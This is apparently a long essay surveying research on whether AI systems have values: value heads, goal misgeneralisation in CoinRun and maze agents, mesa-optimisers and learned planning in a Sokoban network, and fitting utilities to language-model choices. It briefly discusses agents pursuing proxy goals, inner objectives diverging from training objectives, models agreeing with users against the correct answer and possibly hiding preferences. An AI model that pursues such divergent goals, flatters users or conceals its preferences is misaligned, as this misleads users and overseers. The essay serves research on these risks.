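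The test needs a control because the agent uses the same weights in both rooms, so training in one could lower the lever's score by accident. The engineers could give a second agent the same unpleasant experiences with a food that neither lever delivers. The result would suggest that the first agent pressed the lever for the sake of the food only if the lever's score dropped more in that agent than in the second.

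Experiments with rats also show how a negative result can mislead. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry do not press less when full until they have eaten the food in that state. Dayan, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes rats that had to perform two actions in sequence to get a pellet. When full, they performed the second action much less but the first as often as before. Rats that had already eaten the pellets while full cut down on the first action too. An agent can therefore fail the test because it has not learnt that the outcome is now worth less to it, so the engineers should check that it refuses the food before returning it to the levers.

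If a programmer changed the rule for winning, AlphaZero's search would immediately apply the new rule wherever it reached the end of a game, but in the opening it would still depend on a value head trained under the old rule.

| Condition | PPO's value head after training | AlphaZero's value head during search | A deep Q-network's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts choice | Not directly; it rates situations, not actions | Yes, through the positions a move leads to | Yes |
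| Tracks evaluation | Only if its input shows the change and it has learnt to respond | The same, though the search also scores finished games by the rules | Only if its input shows the change and it has learnt to respond |
| Drives choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is distinct from belief | No | Only together with the rule for choosing moves | Only together with the rule for choosing actions |
| Concerns ends | Mixes ends with means | Mixes ends with means | Mixes ends with means |
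| Has a stable owner | The policy whose return it forecasts | The network and search together, for one side in a game | The agent as a whole |

### When the policy and the value head disagree

The best-known evidence on whether a value head matches its agent's behaviour comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They studied agents that stay competent in a new environment but pursue something other than what earned reward in training. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from incompetence, in which an agent gets stuck or dies.

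Their main experiment produced the coin agent mentioned earlier. The researchers used PPO to train agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but the researchers moved it to random places for the test. The agents generally ran past it to the end. They collected it a little more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

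Other agents learnt different substitutes for the intended goal. One that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, which had learnt to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent that earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. This resembles a failed devaluation test, since the agent still sought the extra keys after they had lost their use. The agent might have come to want keys for their own sake, or it might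 have had a habit of approaching them, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The team then examined the value head of the CoinRun agent. Across 950 images, its output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Next they made the wall at the end permeable. The value head's output was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy and the value head shared most of their network, yet they had generalised differently. Langosco and colleagues describe the policy as pursuing "move right" and the value head as favouring "move to the wall".

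Calling the second of these a goal goes too far. In training, a reward was always close to the wall, so a high output from the value head there was an accurate forecast. The space beyond the wall was unfamiliar, and a low output there may reflect only that. But the result is strong evidence against inferring an agent's aims from its value head, because anyone who did so would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

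Later work concentrated on prevention. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a language model. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains the agent to minimize its worst regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99% of levels, and an agent that ignores the coin and always runs to the end earns 10 on those levels and 0 on the rest. Its average return is 9.9 out of a possible 10, so training for a high average creates little incentive to change this behavior. Training to reduce the worst regret creates a much stronger incentive, because the agent's regret is 10 on every level where the coin is elsewhere.

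*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that agents can misgeneralise when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, the usual method of randomising levels produced misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find a policy that minimised the worst expected regret.

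A planner with a wrong objective might also become more dangerous as its other abilities improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a biased model of reward. A better model of the world would help it pursue the wrong goal more competently. An agent like AlphaZero could have a similar problem if its value head misjudged unfamiliar positions, because a better search would be better at finding positions that were rated too highly.

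### Looking for value inside a Pong player

The wall experiment compared a policy with the value head attached to it, but a policy network might also compute its own estimate of value. Even language models that never had a value head can contain estimates of success. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for a similar estimate in PPO agents that played the video game Pong, mainly one whose policy and value networks were separate. They thought the policy network would probably need to represent how good a situation was in order to choose an action.

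They fitted a probe without telling it the true values, using the fact that one player's gain in Pong is the other's loss. If $f(s)$ is the probe's output for one player's view of the game and $f(s')$ is its output for the opponent's view of the same moment, the two should add up to zero. The training loss was

$$(f(s)+f(s'))^2 + \alpha\left[(1-|f(s)|)^2 + (1-|f(s')|)^2\right]$$

The bracketed terms stop the probe from outputting zero for everything, and $\alpha$ sets their weight. Outputs of 1 and −1 give a loss of zero, but a feature unrelated to value can produce them too. For example, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the other side.

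The probes in the policy network found features of this kind, namely which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Early layers of the value network had the same problem, and the researchers had some success finding value only in its late layers. They could find value in the policy network only with supervised probes trained on the value head's outputs.

This is weak evidence that the policy network evaluates situations. The value head was a poor guide because its estimates stayed nearly even until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe trained on them could do quite well by detecting that a point was already lost. Dumas and colleagues presented the work as an initial exploration. They acknowledged that they had not measured how closely any probe matched the true return or the agent's own estimate. They also had not examined the agents with shared networks or thoroughly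 tested a method for removing the obvious features of the ball's position.

One reader suggested moving the paddle so that it missed the ball by an increasing amount, and the researchers agreed this would be a useful addition. The ball's path would stay the same while the agent's chance of winning the point fell, so a probe for value should respond, unlike a probe for the ball's position. If a probe passed this test, researchers would still have to steer the policy network along the probe's direction to find out whether the network used the information.

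## Objectives inside learned search

A network that compared plans before acting would need some quantity to rank them by. AlphaZero makes such comparisons with a search procedure its programmers wrote. Training could also produce a search procedure inside a network's weights, and that procedure could rank plans by a quantity no programmer specified.

### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analyse this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well on the training objective. They call a trained network that is also an optimiser a mesa-optimizer (here, a learned optimiser),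 and they call the objective it uses in its search its mesa-objective (its internal objective).

The definition concerns how a system works rather than what it achieves, so a bottle cap does not meet it, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the internal objective from the behavioural objective, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. That objective is as uninformative as the reward one can recover from any language model's logits.

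An internal objective looks like the strongest candidate for a network's values. It drives choice by definition, because the system acts on the plan that scores highest. Unlike the reward or PPO's value head, it would still affect behaviour after training, because changing it would change which plan the system chooses. It would also guide behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where the system could work out new ways to score well on it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider it dangerous for the internal objective to differ from the training objective. They assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

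### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for the game in 2019, and researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, later trained their own copy. The copy earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for solving the level, and lost 1 for removing a box from a target and 0.1 for every step. Nobody gave the network a model of the game or a search procedure.

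In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found signs of planning in the network's behaviour. The network solved more levels when they showed it the starting position several times before letting it move. Without this extra time, it often walked in a circle near the start of a level. Six extra steps of computation removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that the network usually walked in circles to gain time for computation.

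Extra time might help for reasons other than search, and behaviour alone could not show whether the network was searching. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, FAR.AI's announcement of the work, asked whether it was instead just extracting more complex features from the current position.

### How path channels hold a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's activations directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and it runs the three layers three times for each move. A channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board.

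They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which represent future movements. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

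To test the classification, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and recomputed their activations from the current observation. Erasing the path channels' memory cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

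They also edited channels to change the agent's next action and compared the results with those of linear probes from the 2024 study.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
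| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

In these figures, an edit counts as successful if it could produce any of the alternative actions. On a stricter measure in the 2024 study, the probes averaged only 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. The channels' advantage over the probes is clear for agent movement but within the margin of error for box movement. The next-action channels had the highest scores because they come just before the output. Like logits, they largely reflect a choice the network has already made, so a high score does not make them the best candidates for values.

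### How the network builds and prunes a plan

The network builds its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that update each square's activations from those of nearby squares. Some kernels start path fragments by activating path channels next to the boxes and targets. Others, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, lengthen these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that extend a path straight have larger weights than those that turn it, so a path usually turns only when it cannot go straight.

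Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The plan-extension kernels spread these back along the path, which weakens blocked routes. In one level, the path growing backwards from the target reached a junction, continued straight because the straight kernels were stronger, and ran into a wall. Negative activation spread back from the wall and weakened this route, so the path turned at the junction instead and eventually reached the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

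They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned step had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. Making the negative activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because negative activations in those channels also help to choose between routes.

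A winner-takes-all mechanism makes this choice. If a box could go either down or right, the "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other at the box's square until the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, the network soon settled on one. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two channels, both routes stayed active. They also found path channels, plan-extension kernels and winner-takes-all connections in four other networks they trained separately.

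### Path activations, the value head and the reward

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations resemble a Q-function. Targets contribute positive activation and obstacles negative activation. Both spread along possible routes, and the route with the strongest activation determines the push.

But the activations do not measure expected return. Suppose one box remains, a single reward of 11 awaits (10 for solving the level and 1 for the target), and each push takes one step. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, a route of $n$ pushes has a return of

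$$11 \times 0.97^{n-1} - 0.1\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}0.97^t$$

This is about 8.5 for a route of 7 pushes and 6.5 for one of 13, ignoring any steps the agent takes to walk around the box. A true Q-function would therefore assign a higher value to the shorter route.

The network normally takes the shorter route too, but because its kernels extend all routes at the same speed, so a short route usually connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the other routes. To separate length from completion time, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a head start on two routes of 13 and 7 squares, leaving each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When they left the longer route three squares from completion and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter.

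The network's apparent preference for short routes comes from the order in which it finishes its calculations, so changing that order can remove the preference. The path activations contain no per-step penalty, although an observer of ordinary games would probably infer that the network prefers short routes, and could fit a penalty that predicted its choices well.

The network also has an ordinary value head, whose output does depend on the length of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues think the value head probably counts the active squares in the path channels, since a longer plan means more step penalties. In the 2024 study, probes that read activations averaged over the whole board accounted for 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation in the value head's output. This fits the counting explanation, but the researchers did not trace how the value head calculates its output.

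The network therefore contains two quantities that someone could call its values, and they can favour different routes. Both are distinct from the reward used in training. The path activations select a route without comparing lengths. The value head predicts return but does not select the route.

### Whether the network has a goal

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the Sokoban network is a learned optimiser that acts as an agent. In a talk about the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", though they say only that they can identify "sort of a value function".

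*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim that such networks plan, using a separately trained Sokoban agent. The paper counts an agent as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and added vectors from their probes to make the agent plan the long one. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of levels where the agent itself had to take the long route, and in 56% to 81% of levels where it had to push a box along the long route. Vectors from untrained probes worked in at most about a third of levels. This is strong evidence that the plans affect behaviour. The evidence for evaluation is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which the agent revised a bad plan.

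It is less clear whether the network searches in the sense Hubinger and colleagues meant. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this, partly because they could not find a value for each plan. The winner-takes-all mechanism, discovered later, shows that the network does choose between competing routes, but it compares activation strengths at particular squares rather than scoring the outcome of each complete plan.

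A further objection is that the network has no separate objective to read or replace. It pushes boxes onto targets because its kernels grow paths from targets and boxes, so the goal is part of the search method. The interventions described above changed the next action or the route but did not give the network a different aim. Editing the channels that mark targets might make it treat an ordinary square as a target. That would change where it pushed the boxes, but the weights would still contain the rule that boxes belong on targets.

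An earlier FAR.AI experiment illustrates the objection. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that marks dead ends as negative and spreads the marks until only the path between two points remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that it can optimise only a very limited range of goals. Each maze also had only one path between any two points, so the network never had to rank one successful path above another.

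The best reply is that a system can have a goal without storing it as a separate item. The motivational account of desire doesn't require separate storage, and an interpretationist would attribute the goal to the whole system. If the Sokoban network reliably finds ways to get boxes onto targets, even in unfamiliar levels, it is useful to describe it as having that goal. But if this reply is right, the goal may not be any of the quantities the researchers found.

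The path activations predict and drive the network's choices, but they are a poor measure of its ultimate goals. They mostly represent intermediate steps, such as pushing a box right from a certain square. They change when a route proves impossible, but this shows only that they respond to whether the means still work, not to whether the goal has changed. They also predict pushes that they help cause, which makes them more like intentions than beliefs or desires. A person can intend to turn left at the next corner without wanting to turn left for its own sake.

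### A maze network with an editable target

Before the work on path channels, another network had seemed to have a goal that researchers could read and change. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent mentioned earlier that had learnt to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measures of distance correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4% of about 5,000 mazes, while always guessing the cheese would have been right in 71.4%. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although the agent could not walk through walls.

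Researchers found 11 channels about halfway through a maze-solving network that tracked the location of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely action at a crucial junction in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that layer could send the agent towards a chosen part of the maze. This gave only partial control, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

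Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. The channels are easier to edit than anything corresponding to a goal in the Sokoban network, but they may represent only where the cheese is. Someone who hears that the cheese has moved to the kitchen and goes there has changed their belief about its location but still wants cheese. Editing the channels could likewise change only the agent's belief, so it does not show that the channels meet the condition that a value is distinct from belief. The study also did not show that the agent compared possible routes before choosing one.

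### Chess solutions that do not reach the output

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with an external search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the external search and tested whether the network alone looked ahead. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black captures it with a pawn, and White's rook delivers checkmate.

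They replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where the rook would land two moves later (counting both players' moves) greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct first move. Across the puzzles, changing the equivalent square had an average effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

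Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compared different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network did. Disrupting the squares involved in one promising line often made the network switch to another. Cruz also found information in the network about moves up to the seventh in a line, although the information about the seventh was weak.

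However, the result of look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output layers to its intermediate activations to see which move ranked highest at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked highest at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, and disrupting it made the correct move less likely. But the final layers ranked a different move highest, often a quieter one when the solution required a sacrifice.

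In 97.0% of these cases, the network's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose. The training target also strongly favoured the correct move, so the errors did not come from the target. Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. They attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe play. The experiment supports this, but a habit of playing quiet moves could have a similar effect without any evaluation of safety.

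This undermines part of the case that an internal objective is the strongest candidate for a network's values. Someone who found the chess network's look-ahead and read off the move it favored would predict the wrong action in these puzzles. A quantity inside a search procedure therefore affects the network's choice only to the extent that the rest of the network uses the search's result.

### What is known about language models

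Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from their chess results. Taufeeque and colleagues cite studies that found representations of future tokens in language models that were writing poetry or solving simple block-stacking problems. Such representations suggest some look-ahead, but a model could represent a coming word without ranking several plans by an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues also mention an argument that transformers fit a linear regression to examples in their prompts and are therefore learned optimisers of the regression error, but reply that this is not the behaviour of an agent. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

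Language models also show something like the chess network's overrides. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the correct answer could be read from intermediate layers but late layers replaced it, either because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. So finding a search procedure in a language model would not show that its result determined the answer.

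Models that reason in writing can also search in their written reasoning, by trying several approaches and keeping one. Sandmann and colleagues compare such a model to a chess policy that guides a search, with chains of thought in place of moves. The text may show which options the model compared, but the quantity that determined its choice could still be in the activations.

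## Utilities fitted to choices, and whether anything inside must match them

Researchers have not settled whether language models search internally for plans that serve an objective, but they can easily record what the models choose and fit utilities to those choices. This requires no access to weights or activations, so they can do it even for models that companies keep private.

### Estimating utilities from choices

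The usual method is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each option has an average utility, $\mu$, but that its utility varies randomly from one occasion to the next, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chooser picks whichever option has the higher utility at the time. The probability of choosing A over B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

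Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the random part of the difference has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 1 between the averages gives a probability of 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

The size of a gap depends on this convention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets the standard deviation of each option to 1 instead, so the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a gap of 1 gives only 76%.

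A program fits the utilities by searching for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose a model picks A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. The fitted utilities then differ by 1 in each pair, so the model should pick A over C 98% of the time, which the researcher can check.

But suppose the model picks C over A 84% of the time. The three gaps must add up to zero, whatever the utilities are:

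$$(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_B - \mu_C) + (\mu_C - \mu_A) = 0$$

The choices require each gap to be 1, so the gaps add up to 3 rather than 0, and no utilities fit. If the noise is the same for every option, the program's best fit gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for each pair, although the model clearly favours one option in every pair. Letting the noise differ between options does not solve the problem, because the option with the higher average utility must still win more than half the time.

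### Coherent choices in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone utilities to 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In each prompt, they described two outcomes and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally repeated each prompt ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected those likely to be most informative.

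Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more decisive and more consistent preferences. The probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. The fitted utilities also became better at predicting choices that the researchers had left out of the fit.

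Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models rated a lottery closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two results, for example with a 70% chance of the good result from one start and 20% from the other. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to what one would expect if the model valued them for their likely results. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

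Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their results are good evidence that the choices of large models follow a pattern, and the open-ended questions suggest that the pattern extends beyond choosing between the letters "A" and "B". The results are weaker evidence about where the pattern comes from, because a model that had learnt which answers a sensible assistant would give might also avoid cyclic preferences and prefer a good chance of promotion to a poor one.

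The team therefore also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the model's activations as it read that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the utilities fitted directly to those choices, and probes on later layers did better.

This shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the choices, but not that the model uses that information to choose. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another. A probe on one model's activations might therefore predict another model's choices quite well, though those activations could not have influenced them. Steering tests more directly whether the model uses the information, and Gilg and colleagues later combined it with a probe trained on task choices.

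Mazeika and colleagues also propose "utility control", which they describe as reshaping a model's underlying preferences. They trained a small Llama model so that its probabilities of answering "A" or "B" matched the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. The method does not require finding a utility inside the model, so its success would not show that one exists.

### When a model can decline to choose

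The most widely discussed result of *Utility Engineering* concerned the value of human lives. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Such a ratio can seem more extreme than the choices behind it. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. If $a$ is 0.2 and the difference in $b$ is 0.46, the exchange rate is about 10, but the model picks the favoured country only about 68% of the time when both options save the same number of lives. A high exchange rate can therefore result from a weak response to the number of lives or from a strong preference between countries.

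In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison for 11 countries, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the researchers added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, different option labels, added typos and long passages of programming material. All these checks kept the forced choice, so they could not reveal this effect.

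The neutral answers have at least two explanations. GPT-4o may have valued the lives equally and produced a ranking only because it had to choose. Or it may have had a slight preference that its training taught it not to express when a neutral answer was available. Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. The forced ranking alone does not support the second explanation, because it would appear in either case.

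Khan and colleagues found similar problems in other tests. They gave five models 180 questions from international surveys and changed only the order of the answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The models' answers often changed, on average, by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human responses. In a hiring exercise, the models compared cover letters that expressed contrasting cultural values. Their ratings shifted when the prompt asked for reasons first or changed the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. The shift between roles is weaker evidence, since an applicant and a manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

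They conclude that the models largely construct their answers in response to the question's format. The study covers cultural values and one comparison from *Utility Engineering*, so it does not show that all 500 outcomes would lose their ranking. But later work suggests the problem is common. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked to state a preference. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral. "Depends" can be a sensible answer to a moral question, but it does not help rank the options.

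### Good predictions and bad fits

Two studies seem to disagree about whether a single utility ranking describes a model's choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model it tested broke a rule that choices must follow if they come from a single ranking with the same noise for every option.

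Strong stochastic transitivity is the rule that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A model breaks this rule if it picks A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Giving A the highest utility and C the lowest still predicts the model's more common choice in all three pairs. A ranking can therefore predict very accurately which option usually wins while mispredicting how often it wins.

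The version of the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used can also break this rule, because it allows more noise for some outcomes than others. For example, suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. So a violation rules out a single ranking with equal noise, but a single ranking with unequal noise could still produce it.

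*Multiple latent orderings* proposes instead that a model's choices reflect several rankings, and reports that this predicts the choices better. Several coherent rankings can together produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B equally often. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. An average utility would be the same for all three options and would hide the rankings the model was using.

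Utilities that fit a model's choices well also may not predict its other behavior. The writing-competition study described earlier found that models did not write better when the prize was an outcome they ranked higher. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore offers models real tasks instead of asking about hypothetical outcomes. It also cites a study that found only moderate coherence between models' stated preferences and their actual choices.

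Researchers can also use a model's judgments to estimate someone else's utilities. If a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that $10 would make up for swapping the lamp for the clock. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such judgments. This finding concerns the model's beliefs about other people, so it does not show that the model's own preferences are inconsistent.

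### Separating goals from planning

The Thurstone model assumes that a chooser picks the option with the higher utility, apart from random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on assumptions of this kind. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$, which stands for what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns what it wants into behaviour. Its policy is

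$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to work out both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Suppose an agent always turns right at a junction. It may want to turn right and choose the action with the highest reward, or it may want to avoid turning right and choose the action with the lowest reward. It may also want nothing and have a planner that turns right whatever the reward is.

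The case of opposite goals is general. Define the reversed planner $-p$ as the one that treats every reward as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Someone who pursues health competently therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill and is perfectly incompetent at it. An observer cannot tell which description is right by watching the agent in more situations. This makes the problem worse than the shaping problem with logits, which arises even if the observer knows that the agent is optimal.

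The observer cannot rule out the strange explanations of the agent at the junction by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the strange explanations are among the simplest, because each needs only a few instructions beyond those that describe the policy. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original. A realistic explanation of human behaviour needs much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on the price they will pay for wine.

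These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that makes the realistic explanation very short. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is also a conjecture, but the main point does not depend on it, because simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People agree about one another's motives as often as they do because they share such assumptions.

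In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. They infer that the model answers "A" when it is indifferent, so they average the results from the two orders, which gives each option 50%. Averaging improved the fit for many models, which supports this interpretation. But the interpretation is still an assumption about the planner, since a model that slightly preferred the car but had a stronger habit of answering "A" could give the same answers.

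With access to a network's activations, researchers could reduce the ambiguity by checking whether the agent at the junction predicts and compares the results of turning or only has a habit of turning right. They would still have to decide what to call any numbers they found. If the network gives each action a number and picks the action with the highest, they could call the number "goodness", or call its negative "badness" and say that the network picks the least bad action. They could also say that it seeks badness and plans perversely, unless they make the ordinary assumption that agents tend to pursue what they want, which seems reasonable but does not come from the activations.

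### The case against value in the brain

A fitted utility is a number in a researcher's records, so it cannot drive a model's choices. Only something inside the model can, and it is an open question whether a system whose choices fit a utility must contain a matching quantity. Neuroscientists have debated the same question for decades.

In the economists' view, utility is a summary of choices. Milton Friedman illustrated this by comparing people to a skilled billiards player, who shoots as if doing geometrical calculations that the player may be unable to do. Many neuroscientists went further and looked for utility in the brain, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. They found many neurons whose activity rose or fell with the value of what an animal was offered.

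In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv argue that these findings do not show that the brain normally chooses by computing values. By "value" they mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale where any two goods can be compared. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it needs them.

One part of their case is that people can choose without valuing anything in this sense. Suppose someone comparing two flats takes the larger one if the rents differ by less than £50, and the cheaper one otherwise. Flat A costs £900 and has 40 square metres, B costs £940 and has 50, and C costs £980 and has 60. The person chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices form a cycle with no randomness, so no utility can describe them. With other flats, the same rule might produce no cycles, and a utility would fit the choices well even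 though the person had never computed one.

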